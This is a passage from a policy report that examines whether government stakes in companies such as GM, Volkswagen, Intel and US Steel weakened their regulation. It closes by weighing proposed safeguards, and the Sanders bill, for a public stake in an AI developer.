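The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mistakenly declined to investigate in 2007, before the government owned a stake in the company, and again in 2010, when it did. In 2007 one of the agency's own officials had proposed an investigation, and a police report in its files had already connected the switch to the airbags. Later inquiries blamed poor analysis and staff who did not understand how the airbags worked. The 2010 refusal could reflect leniency caused by government ownership, but it could also reflect the agency's continued misunderstanding of the problem.

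An internal investigation that GM commissioned found that the company's board did not learn of the defect until February 2014, although the timing of the recall, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, looks suspicious. The Treasury had helped choose most of the first board after the rescue, but this did not give it the information it would have needed to protect drivers.

In June 2011, a Chevrolet Volt, GM's plug-in hybrid, caught fire three weeks after NHTSA had crash-tested it, but the public learned of the fire only in November. Republicans in Congress asked whether the agency had kept quiet to protect a company the government partly owned. The agency denied it, and its formal investigation of the Volt closed in January 2012 without finding a defect trend. Nobody proved that the government's stake had delayed the disclosure.

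In 2012, while the US government still owned shares in GM, the Obama administration completed standards meant to roughly double the fuel economy of new cars by 2025. GM supported them. Republicans accused the administration of using its power over the rescued carmakers to get them to agree. If that accusation was right, the government's stake made it easier to regulate.

### Diesel fraud at Volkswagen, and an inquiry into Renault

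The German state of Lower Saxony owns about 12% of Volkswagen's capital and 20% of its votes, and two of its ministers sit on the 20-member supervisory board. A special law requires a majority of more than 80% for major decisions, so the state can block them. It has mostly used this influence to protect factories and jobs.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia had found the discrepancy in tests published the year before. Neither Lower Saxony's two directors on Volkswagen's board nor any German regulator had exposed the fraud.

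But Lower Saxony did not regulate car emissions. A federal agency approved new models, and the federal government owned no Volkswagen shares. Regulators in other European countries missed the fraud too, and American regulators took six years to find it. Several companies without a state shareholder also sold diesel cars that polluted far more on the road than in tests. Weak European testing and the political importance of carmakers explain more of this failure than Lower Saxony's stake does.

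Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen still brought the state government and the company awkwardly close. In 2017 the state's premier, Stephan Weil, admitted that his office had shown Volkswagen a draft of a speech about the emissions scandal before he gave it to the state parliament. He said that the company had only checked facts and that his criticism had stayed in.

Lower Saxony's shares in Volkswagen did not stop the state from collecting a large penalty from the company. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig, a city in the state, ordered Volkswagen to pay €1 billion, which went to the state's budget. The state owned 12% of Volkswagen's capital, so as a shareholder it bore about €120 million of the cost, leaving it a net gain of about €880 million. A government that keeps the fines can profit from punishing a company it partly owns, at least when other shareholders own most of it.

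France's stake in Renault led to a more serious accusation. The state held almost 20% when it set up an inquiry into diesel emissions after the Volkswagen scandal. In 2016 members of the inquiry told the Financial Times that its published report had left out important evidence about Renault's cars. They were alleging the kind of leniency that critics of public stakes fear. But even if the inquiry protected Renault, other French authorities still pursued the company. Fraud investigators passed their own findings to prosecutors, and in 2021 magistrates charged Renault with deception, which it denied.

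France paid about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its holding in the carmaker from 15% so that it could win a shareholder vote and keep extra voting rights, according to R Street. The think tank, which opposes government stakes in AI companies, presents this as proof that even minority ownership gives governments control. France won the vote, but it used its shares to keep its influence over the company rather than to make cars cleaner.

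### A regulatory holiday for Deutsche Telekom

R Street also cites Deutsche Telekom, the former German telephone monopoly, which it accuses of using its state backing to lobby for rules that protected its old copper network. A better-documented case began in 2006, when the federal government and its development bank together owned about 32% of the shares. Deutsche Telekom was planning to spend €3 billion on a faster broadband network and wanted an assurance that regulators would not make it share the new lines with competitors. In 2007 the German parliament passed a law that largely exempted such "new markets" from regulation. The European Commission took Germany to court, and in 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled the law illegal.

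This is one of the few cases in which a government exempted a company it partly owned from rules that applied to others. The company offered investment in return, not shares, and the government defended the law as a way to encourage new networks. In 2003, the FCC similarly freed American telephone companies' new fibre lines from most sharing rules, though the US government owned no part of those companies. So the German government's stake may have helped the company, but it was not necessary. A European authority that owned no shares in the company ended the exemption.

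### Japan Tobacco's shareholder and supervisor

By law, Japan's finance ministry must own more than a third of Japan Tobacco, which makes most of the country's cigarettes. The ministry also approves the company's business plan and the price of cigarettes, licenses tobacco shops and sets the wording of health warnings. It does so under a 1984 law whose purpose is to develop the tobacco industry soundly and secure tax revenue.

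Japanese tobacco rules have been weak by the standards of rich countries. Packs carry written warnings but no pictures of diseased lungs. In 2017 the health ministry proposed to ban smoking in all but the smallest bars. The ministry owned no tobacco shares itself, but it needed the support of a government that owned some. Members of the governing party close to the tobacco industry objected, and the law passed in 2018 exempted small existing restaurants, about half of all restaurants.

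The finance ministry's shares probably give it a smaller financial motive than tobacco taxes do. The ministry owns about 667 million shares, so the 2024 dividend of ¥194 a share brought it about ¥129 billion. Tobacco taxes bring national and local government about ¥2 trillion a year, roughly 15 times as much. Even if the ministry sold all its shares, it would still have a strong reason to want people to smoke.

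Thailand's experience suggests that who regulates a company matters more than whether the government owns a stake in it. The Thai government owns all of the country's main cigarette maker, but the health ministry writes the tobacco-control rules. In 2019 Thailand became the first country in Asia to require plain packs without logos. In Japan, the finance ministry sets the rules on warnings and also collects the government's money from tobacco.

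### China's 1% shares

Chinese government funds have bought stakes of about 1% in important subsidiaries of internet companies. These "special management shares" come with the right to appoint a director. In April 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. The seat went to an official from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The social network Weibo had accepted a similar stake in 2020, as did a subsidiary of the online retailer Alibaba in January 2023. One of the main investors is a fund that the regulator set up with the finance ministry.

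The same authorities were already regulating these companies heavily. Chinese regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market power and fined the taxi app Didi 8 billion yuan in 2022 for breaking data laws. They could also remove an app from every Chinese app store. The shares let officials hear about plans early and object before the company acted.

By 2023 the fines had become less frequent, and some observers saw the shares as a quieter way to keep control after the crackdown. In that case, the shares would have partly replaced the fines. But China kept issuing new rules. In August 2023 it began to require companies that offered chatbots and other generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment if their products could influence public opinion. These rules applied whether or not the state owned 1% of the company.

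The Chinese government uses both ownership and regulation to control what people read and say online, so the two don't conflict. A 1% stake earns too little for the authorities to care much about the share price. China shows that a government can own a tiny stake in a company and still regulate it strictly, but these rules protect the ruling party at least as much as the public.

### Sorting the cases

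| How the stake or seat affected regulation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Someone argued that ownership could replace rules | Comsat in 1962, but for full public ownership, which Congress rejected |
| The regulator held back, or critics say it did, because of the government's position in the company | Freddie Mac for about a year; Renault and the Chevrolet Volt, according to critics |
| The owner gave the company special treatment, for which the stake was one possible reason | Deutsche Telekom's exemption; Japan Tobacco |
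| Regulation was weak mainly for other reasons | The Union Pacific, Fannie Mae, GM's ignition switch, Volkswagen |
| Regulation held or grew | Comsat under the FCC, GM's fuel standards, Chinese internet companies |

Comsat was the only case where anyone openly made the substitution argument, and nobody there applied it to a few board seats or a minority stake. Lobbyists may have used it in private, where it would leave little evidence. But when Fannie Mae and Deutsche Telekom lobbied hard in public, Fannie Mae argued from cheap mortgages and Deutsche Telekom from new investment. Companies usually have more persuasive arguments against regulation than partial government ownership.

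The government's directors rarely stopped serious misconduct. At the Union Pacific, one of them took part in it, and at GM, the whole board was unaware of it. Outsiders did better. American researchers exposed misconduct at Volkswagen, and a European court struck down Deutsche Telekom's exemption from regulation. Combining regulation with ownership or a board seat did the most damage where one person or ministry held both roles, as at Freddie Mac and Japan Tobacco, and no independent authority could step in.

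## How has Washington treated the companies it has bought into since 2025?

The second Trump administration has bought into dozens of companies that it also regulates, so its record with them is the closest guide to how it would treat an AI developer it partly owned. As of July 2026, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a running list from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, included 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion. The Commerce Department had taken part in 17 of them, the Defense Department in seven, the Development Finance Corporation (DFC) in six and the Energy Department in two. The agency counts add up to 32, presumably because some deals involved more than one agency.

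The number has grown since. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026), published on 1 December, also mentions a report that Trump has raised the idea of investing in the chip designer Nvidia. Counts differ because some holdings are hard to classify. Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes pending deals and unused warrants but leaves out the DFC's investments.

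The government publishes no complete list of its stakes in companies. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found that only the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) had clear legal authority to own shares, which Congress gave it in 2018 for development projects abroad. The Commerce Department has bought its stakes mostly with money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking, and the Defense Department has relied on the Defense Production Act. The bank and carmaker rescues of 2008 and 2009 at least drew on a fund that Congress had created and given its own inspector general.

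### Intel traded grant conditions for shares

In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to sell the Commerce Department 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. Two weeks earlier Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, shows that the government's money came from existing programmes. About $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act grants that Intel had already won, and $3.2 billion was for a programme to make chips for the military.

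The government also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, the part that manufactures chips, falls below 51%. If Intel sold the foundry when Intel shares were trading at $60, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $14.4 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants therefore discourage a sale but don't let the government veto one.

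The government has little say in anything else at Intel. It must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, except where a vote would break the agreement or harm Intel's relationship with the government. Intel said in its press release that the government would have no board seat and no right to inside information.

Days after signing, the Commerce Department released Intel from many of the conditions on its grants. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the changes.

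| Condition on the grants | After the deal |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before receiving money | Removed |
| Share some of the cash from very profitable projects with the government | Removed |
| Follow workforce policies that go beyond the law | Removed |
| Spend no grant money on dividends or buying back shares | Kept |
| Limit new chip factories in certain foreign countries | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign organisations | Kept |

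Among the companies the government has bought into, Intel has the best-documented deal. Intel gave up equity, and the government dropped conditions that Intel would otherwise have had to meet. The Commerce Department could previously have withheld money if Intel fell behind on a factory. Now it is a shareholder that must normally vote with the board, so it has less control over those projects than it did before it owned shares.

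The conditions, however, were terms of a subsidy rather than regulation. They applied to Intel because it had accepted the grants, and the deal did not exempt it from any environmental, workplace or competition law. But like the grant conditions, the commitments that AI developers have made to the White House are not required by any general law, so a similar deal with an AI developer could drop them without Congress changing any statute.

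### MP Materials sells to its shareholder

MP Materials mines rare earths in California and makes magnets for missiles and electric motors. In July 2025 the Defense Department invested $400 million in the company and could end up owning 15% of it, according to CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026). The department also agreed to buy the output of a new magnet factory, lent money for an expansion and guaranteed a minimum price for the company's rare earths.

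The government guarantees MP Materials a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for ten years. If the market price were $60, the government would owe the company $50 for every kilogram the guarantee covers, so a competitor that drove prices down would cost the government money. CFR's *The Shareholder State* warns that a government with such an interest might be reluctant to support a recycler or a company that makes magnets without rare earths, and that ownership could distort permits and enforcement. The package it describes contains no exemption from environmental or mining rules, so for now any favouritism would mostly affect which companies get public money.

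### The golden share in US Steel

The government got its golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was "not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews".

The government's share in US Steel pays nothing, but the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, buy American competitors or cut the investment Nippon promised. Some decisions to close or idle existing plants also need consent, according to a company summary quoted in Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. None of these powers covers pollution or accidents. US Steel's charter gives the powers to Donald J. Trump by name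 while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments, as Spotlight PA (2025) reported.

In September 2025 the administration used its golden share to block a plan to stop work at US Steel's plant in Granite City, Illinois, according to Fortune (2025). A golden share can therefore change what a company does within weeks, at least when the charter covers the decision.

On 20 November, Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the company's board. It also let William Kimmitt, the department's under secretary for international trade, use the president's powers of consent. Kimmitt's part of the department investigates whether foreign producers are selling steel in the United States at unfairly low prices, and import duties on that steel help US Steel. Kimmitt therefore helps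 supervise the company and decide how much foreign competition it faces.

### A pollution waiver one day later

The day after signing the letter, Trump exempted coke plants for two years from a pollution rule. Coke is baked coal that steelmakers burn in blast furnaces. US Steel's coke plant at Clairton, near Pittsburgh, is the largest in North America. The Biden administration's 2024 rule would have made such plants measure benzene, which causes cancer, at their boundaries and plan a clean-up if the level passed 7 micrograms per cubic metre.

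US Steel said it had asked for the exemption, according to The Allegheny Front's *Trump reverses course on coke oven rule for toxic air pollution*. The law allows one if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires it. In his proclamation, *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump said that both conditions were met and that the rule could force plants to close. But the EPA, under Trump's own appointees, had estimated that the rule would cost the whole industry about $4 million a year, while the industry claimed it would cost billions.

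The timing looks suspicious. The administration delayed the rule in July 2025, then withdrew the delay in October. E&E News' *Trump admin flip-flops again on coke industry break* reports that Trump's appointees at the EPA had decided the industry did not need the relief. Trump granted it a month later, just as he was putting an official on US Steel's board.

The strongest evidence against favouritism is that the exemption covered almost a dozen coke plants, most of them owned by other companies. Trump also excused 68 coal-fired power plants from limits on mercury and other toxic pollution. US Steel probably could have obtained the exemption without giving the government anything. The golden share also would not have earned the government any money from the company's lower costs.

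The golden share could still have influenced the decision in another way, by making Trump personally responsible for keeping US Steel's plants open. He had promised to protect them, and a rule that might close one threatened that promise. In his letter, Trump describes the share as a means to "oversee U.S. Steel's activities", but he meant overseeing production. He does not argue in the letter or the proclamation that a government director made the benzene rule unnecessary. After the exemption, the government had a director at US Steel but lacked the boundary measurements that would have shown how much benzene was reaching the neighbours.

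Other federal agencies have criticised US Steel. An explosion at its Clairton plant in August 2025 killed two workers and injured 11 people. The federal workplace safety agency issued ten citations and fined the company $118,214 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The fine is small for a steelmaker, but it is not a sign of leniency, because the law limits such fines to about $16,500 for each ordinary serious violation. In August 2026 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026), which investigates accidents but cannot issue fines, blamed an improvised procedure, the poor location of buildings and an ineffective safety system.

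These two agencies did their ordinary work after a fatal accident, when leniency toward the company would have been hard to defend. The president granted the exemption before anyone could know what harm the missing measurements might have revealed. An AI developer with a government shareholder might likewise face strict investigators after a disaster but weaker requirements to look for danger beforehand.

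### A road for Trilogy Metals

Trilogy Metals, a small Canadian company, owns half of a venture to mine copper in northern Alaska's Ambler district, which has no road access. On 6 October 2025 the White House announced that the government would pay $35.6 million for 10% of the company, with warrants for a further 7.5%. The same day, Trump approved a 211-mile road to the district. The Biden administration had rejected the road in 2024 because it could harm caribou and people who depend on hunting and fishing.

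Trilogy's copper is worth little without a road. The government approved one while it was buying shares in the company, which raised the value of its own investment, and Trilogy's share price roughly tripled the next day. No other deal in the portfolio so openly combines a government stake with an official approval.

But Trump had backed the road long before the government sought a stake. His first administration approved it in 2020, and on his first day back in office in January 2025 he ordered officials to restore that approval, so the stake can't have been his original reason. The stake matters more for future decisions, because the government now stands to lose money if a review finds that the road or the mine is doing too much damage. An administration that wanted to stop the road would have to write down a public investment.

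### Finding customers for Intel

The Commerce Department has helped Intel in ways unrelated to regulation. The New York Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the heads of other technology companies, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. Patterson and Mallaby discuss the calls in a CFR podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, and Mallaby suspects that OpenAI offered the government shares partly because it hoped for a similar "chief salesperson".

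Such calls do not relax any rule for Intel, but they differ from ordinary salesmanship because Lutnick's department also decides which companies may export advanced technology. A chief executive who depends on those decisions might find it hard to ignore him. The effect on Intel's competitors could resemble that of a rule favouring Intel, except that they could not challenge the calls in court.

The government's Intel shares had risen in value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion by July, according to Roytburg. They have since lost some of that value. Claims Journal's *Intel Sued By Shareholders Following 29% Stock Plunge* (2026) reports that investors accused Intel in November of hiding the effects of a slowdown in its business. If the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated the same accusation, it would be investigating a company whose largest shareholder is another part of the government.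 That would be a better test of whether regulators are lenient toward such a company than anything Intel has faced so far.

In December 2025, competition officials made a decision that helped Intel, clearing Nvidia's plan to invest $5 billion in the company. But Nvidia was buying only a small minority of the shares, and regulators seldom block such purchases, whoever else owns the company.

### Paying for permission to export

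In the clearest case of the government relaxing a rule in exchange for money, it took revenue rather than shares. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. In return, the administration allowed the sales, which export controls had blocked on national security grounds. The administration later arranged to take 25% of Nvidia's sales of a more powerful chip, according to Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths*.

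If Nvidia sold $10 billion of these chips, the government would receive $2.5 billion, but it would receive nothing if it blocked the sales as too dangerous. Critics fear a similar conflict of interest from a public stake in an AI developer. The conflict is stronger here because the payments depend directly on the sales that the security rule restricts.

The chip deals are stronger evidence about bargains than the pollution waiver or the Alaskan road, because they show that this administration will accept a financial interest as part of a decision to relax a security control. They also weaken the claim that a bargain requires shares, since a company can offer money instead.

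### Why an AI developer would be a harder test

Most of the companies in the portfolio mine or process metals, make chips or develop quantum computers. They answer to environmental, workplace and securities regulators, but no official has to decide every few months whether their main products are too dangerous to sell. Officials have therefore rarely had to choose between a part-owned company's revenue and public safety. The EPA estimated that the benzene rule would have cost a whole industry $4 million a year, while holding back a leading AI model could cost one company billions.

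The deals are also recent. The government has owned its Intel shares for little more than a year, which is how long the Chemical Safety Board needed to finish its report on a single explosion. A gradual weakening of enforcement might not become visible until researchers can compare several years of inspections and fines.

Even then, they would have to separate the effect of ownership from the administration's general dislike of regulation. When Lutnick explained the golden share, Fortune (2025) noted that the White House was intervening aggressively in a private company while promising to strip away rules for business. A rule that officials relaxed for a part-owned company but enforced against its competitors would help show the effect of ownership. No clear example has come to light. The coke exemption doesn't qualify because competitors received it too, and the Alaskan road doesn't because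 Trump had approved it five years before the government bought any shares.

### The lawsuit over Intel's shares

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is asking a court to rule that the government's stake in Intel, its largest, is illegal. He filed a derivative suit in March 2026, meaning that he sued on Intel's behalf and the company would receive any money he won from its directors. The *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) names Tan, the directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department as defendants. It alleges that the directors broke their fiduciary duties by giving the government $11 billion of stock for almost nothing after the government made "extortionary" threats, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026).

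In return for its shares, Intel received $5.7 billion sooner than it otherwise would have, and it no longer had to meet the milestones or share profits. Whether that was a fair price depends partly on how likely Intel was to receive the grants anyway. When it announced the deal, Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might later decide the transaction was unauthorised.

The Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware's Court of Chancery to a federal court in April (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026). Court papers have since added to the evidence of pressure. The department told Intel that the deal was not a negotiation, according to WIRED's reporting on the papers, summarised in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

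If Paisner wins on the question of authority, the Commerce Department might need a new law before it could take shares in an AI developer. If he loses, other departments could treat the Intel deal as a model. Whichever way the case goes, the papers suggest that the Commerce Department used its control over Intel's grants to obtain shares, and it can also restrict the models an AI developer sells.

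### A bill to authorise the stakes

A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would give federal investments a legal framework and, according to Patterson, retroactively approve the existing ones. In July she expected Congress to do little more in 2026 once members left to campaign for the midterm elections. Congress had already expanded the DFC's powers with a 2025 law that created a $5 billion fund for the agency's share purchases and let it own up to 40% of a company.

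Clear legal authority would answer Paisner's main objection, but it would not by itself stop a shareholder from influencing a regulator. Mallaby hoped Congress would also deal with conflicts of interest, including those of the president's family and friends. According to Roytburg, ethics filings show that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Patterson doubted that Congress would agree on limits to conflicts of interest, because a similar provision had already stalled a cryptocurrency bill.

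## Can a public stake be set up so that regulation keeps its force?

Governments usually try to protect regulation from their own shareholdings by having one public body hold the shares and another regulate the company. An inspector who doesn't answer to the government's fund manager has less reason to worry about how a safety order will affect the share price. Governments have tried this for telephone companies, oil fields and banks, with mixed results. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, holds the government's Intel shares and also controls which chips Intel may export.

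### International rules on owners and regulators

The broadest rule comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which ministers revised in May 2024, calls for a complete separation of policy-making, ownership and market regulation. Without that separation, the guidelines warn, the state becomes "a major market player and an arbitrator". They say governments should put their shares in a single ownership body, enforce the same laws against their own companies as against competitors, and keep the ownership body separate from agencies that are major customers of those companies. The Defense Department does not meet that last standard, because it owns part of MP Materials and has promised to buy its magnets.

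The OECD guidelines are not binding, and they apply only to companies that a government controls, normally through a majority of the votes. A golden share could count as control if its powers were wide enough, but a passive 5% stake in OpenAI, like the one the company reportedly offered, would not.

Telecommunications has stricter rules because governments opened the industry to competition while they still owned the main competitor. In the 1990s the biggest supplier in almost every country was a state-owned monopoly, according to the Digital Regulation Platform's *Regulatory independence*. The World Trade Organization's reference paper, which many countries accepted as a binding commitment, requires a regulator "separate from, and not accountable to, any supplier" of basic telephone services. This wording is from a draft, the WTO's *Negotiating Group on Basic Telecommunications* (1996).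 The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counted 12 countries with a national telecoms regulator in 1990 and 101 by the end of 2000.

The trade rule separates the regulator from the telephone company but not from the ministry that owns the company's shares. The European Union closed this gap in a 2002 telecoms directive. Its chapter *National Regulatory Authorities* required countries that kept ownership or control of an operator to ensure "effective structural separation" between regulating and owning. The EU's current telecoms code repeats the requirement in its article *Independence of national regulatory and other competent authorities*.

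Germany's parliament exempted Deutsche Telekom's new network from regulation in 2007, when the European rule separating the regulator from the shareholder was already in force. The separation did not prevent the exemption, because legislators changed the law that the regulator had to apply. But in the study of European connection prices, state ownership raised prices less where regulators had more safeguards, so separation probably helps in ordinary decisions.

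None of these rules would stop the US government from putting AI shares and AI regulation in the same department. But the United States has accepted the principle of separating ownership from regulation in telecoms, where its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada forbids a regulator to hold a financial interest in a company it regulates.

### How Norway divided its oil industry

On 14 June 1972 Norway's parliament voted to create a state oil company, Statoil, and a regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, according to Offshore Norge, the industry's association. According to Industriminne's *Statoil as a red thread in Norway's oil model* (2019), a ministry had overall responsibility for policy and awarded drilling licences, the directorate managed the resource and regulated, and Statoil did business. The directorate employed its own engineers and geologists, so the ministry did not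 have to rely on Statoil's account of a field.

The separation was weaker in practice. Finn Lied, the industry minister who helped create Statoil, later chaired it for ten years, and his deputy, Arve Johnsen, became its first chief executive. Thurber and Istad, in *Norway's Evolving Champion*, write that under Johnsen the company "aggressively flexed its political muscles" to get special advantages in licensing. The government responded in the mid-1980s by moving a large part of Statoil's oil field interests into direct state ownership, which reduced the money the company controlled.

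One ministry also held the state's shares in Statoil and awarded the licences for decades. Rolf Wiborg, a former official at the directorate, called this a fundamental problem, according to Sweetcrude Reports. In 2015 the ministry decided how the partners would divide a giant new field in which Statoil held the largest interest. It reduced the portion of a smaller private company that had rejected the other partners' agreement, and an analyst told a Norwegian newspaper that this could be "a vendetta", NewsInEnglish.no reported. But the ministry also cut the state's own direct portion, so this was not simply an owner favouring itself. The government did not move its shares in the company, by then renamed Equinor, to the trade ministry until 2022.

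### Norway's separate safety authority

The directorate also had a conflict of interest that had nothing to do with shares. It was supposed to get as much value as possible out of the oil fields and to police safety on the platforms, but a platform that stops for repairs produces no oil. So in January 2004 the government moved the safety inspectors into a new Petroleum Safety Authority, which answered to the labour ministry.

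That November, gas escaped from a well beneath Statoil's Snorre A platform while more than 200 people were on board. The state owned over 70% of Statoil, but this evidently did not stop the new authority's inspectors from publishing a damning report. The authority called the blowout one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf and blamed failures at several levels of the company. Statoil later paid a fine of 80 million kroner.

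In 2019, however, Norway's public auditors found that the authority too often failed to check whether companies had fixed the problems it identified. Their examples included a Statoil refinery and a platform run by the Italian company Eni, which suggests that the authority was too trusting in general rather than especially lenient toward the state's company.

If the Commerce Department took a stake in an AI developer, as it did in Intel, the United States would separate ownership from regulation less than Norway did even in 2004.

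| Job | Norwegian oil in 2004 | AI with a Commerce Department stake |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the shares | Oil ministry | Commerce Department |
| Decide who may operate or sell | Oil ministry | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Supply technical expertise | Petroleum Directorate, under the oil ministry | CAISI, inside the Commerce Department |
| Police safety | Petroleum Safety Authority, under the labour ministry | No separate body |

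### Why other countries could not copy it

Development agencies have often recommended Norway's arrangement to other oil producers. *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten countries and concluded that an oil industry can succeed without this arrangement. Separation worked where the state had capable institutions and political parties competed for power. Capable officials can judge what the company tells them, and an opposition party has a reason to expose a minister who protects the company. Norway had both before it found oil, including officials with experience of regulating other natural resources.

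Leaders without serious rivals often managed well enough with a single body that both ran and regulated the industry, although Thurber and colleagues warn that this might not survive a change of leader. The hardest cases had lively politics and weak institutions, and an earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, gives Nigeria as the example. The country has had a regulator outside its national oil company since the late 1980s, but several presidents have served as their own oil minister, with authority over both the regulator and the company.

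Heller and Marcel (2012), in *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*, explain that three bodies need three sets of experts, so a country with few petroleum engineers may end up with three weak bodies. They suggest that some countries should begin with one strong organisation and divide it later, but warn that this works only if other institutions have become strong enough to check the oil company by then.

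Someone could use this research to defend combining ownership and oversight of AI. Government agencies struggle to hire AI researchers, so perhaps they should rely on the companies' experts until they have their own. But these studies mostly judged success by whether countries produced oil efficiently and collected the revenue. The earlier version of the ten-country study explicitly leaves out human welfare. A combined body that is good at producing oil may still be bad at preventing blowouts, just as the American weapons plants were good at making warheads but bad at handling waste. The United States also has the money to build a capable safety regulator if Congress wants one.

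### Britain's bank shares

After rescuing several banks in 2008, the British government owned up to 84% of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and 43% of Lloyds. It put the shares in a new company, UK Financial Investments (UKFI), which the Treasury owned. UKFI had to protect the value of the taxpayers' investment and eventually sell it, while taking financial stability and competition into account. It voted the shares and questioned the boards, but it was not supposed to interfere in daily decisions such as loans or individual pay. The Financial Services Authority, which regulated banks, stayed separate.

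The arrangement seems to have protected regulation fairly well. In 2013 the authority fined RBS £87.5 million for manipulating Libor, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. That same year, Parliament passed a law requiring large banks to separate their ordinary banking from their riskier trading. The government had introduced a yearly tax on banks in 2011. Both measures reduced the profits of banks the government partly owned and hoped to sell.

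UKFI was less successful at keeping ministers away from the banks. Ministers pressed RBS over bonuses, lending and the size of its investment bank. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that UKFI did little to conceal the government's direct influence. Some of this influence supported the regulators. When American authorities also fined RBS over Libor, the government insisted that the money come out of bankers' bonuses.

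Where UKFI did keep its distance, the lack of an active owner hurt people. Between 2008 and 2013, an RBS unit that handled struggling small businesses mistreated many of them, according to a review that the financial regulator commissioned. In 2018 the regulator decided that it could not discipline the unit's managers, mainly because the law left most business lending unregulated. The government owned most of the bank but had deliberately chosen not to manage it. The case for public ownership depends on gaps like this one, where no rule applies and only the owner could have stopped the managers.

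### Kalash's safeguards for AI

S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, offers the most complete set of safeguards for an AI stake. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) notes that companies might want a public shareholder because giving up a little equity "may be cheaper than facing punitive regulation", competition cases or a forced break-up. Kalash wants public ownership to be "structurally passive" so that companies can't use it to gain leniency.

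A ring-fenced public fund would hold the shares, and no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI could run it. The fund's votes would be limited or suspended. It would either have no board seats or fill them with independent people with a narrow financial task. The company would get no exemption from competition law, liability or safety rules, no preference in public contracts and no automatic rescue. Independent regulators and courts would enforce general safety laws rather than rely on shareholder pressure.

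The first safeguard would rule out some options under discussion in Washington. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers to put AI shares into Trump accounts, according to a Semafor report that Fortune (2026) cites. Under Kalash's conditions, Lutnick's department could not run the fund because it tests AI models and has restricted their sale. Under Bessent's plan, officials would not hold the shares, but parents might object to a costly safety order.

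A ring-fenced fund stops the shareholder from giving orders to the regulator, but the president would still be above both. A president who had promised the public rising payments could ask a safety agency to hold off on acting, whichever department held the shares. Suspending the fund's voting rights would not prevent this, since a strict order would still lower the fund's value.

Kalash's ban on immunity would also be hard to enforce if officials were quietly lenient. A court can strike down a written exemption, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the US Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. If officials simply opened fewer investigations into a part-owned developer, courts generally couldn't make them open more. Congress could make the leniency easier to see by requiring agencies to publish, for each developer, how many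 inspections they made, how long each case took and what penalty followed. Where a model's test results are classified, an outside auditor with access to them could compare developers in the same way.

### The Sanders bill against those standards

The Sanders bill fails most of these tests deliberately, because it is meant to give the public control.

| Kalash's safeguard | S. 4825 |
|---|---|
| A fund outside any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI | Partly met. Commissioners have fixed terms, but the commission is inside the Treasury. |
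| Limited or suspended votes | Not met. The commission must use all its voting rights. |
| No board seats, or independent directors with a financial task | Not met. The fund takes as many seats as it can, and its directors pursue five goals. |
| No immunity from other laws | Not fully met. The bill protects the fund's directors, and board actions that advance its goals, from liability or challenge on that ground. Its official summary mentions no savings clause. |
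| No automatic rescue | Met for the fund's own money, which can't go to a failing AI company. |

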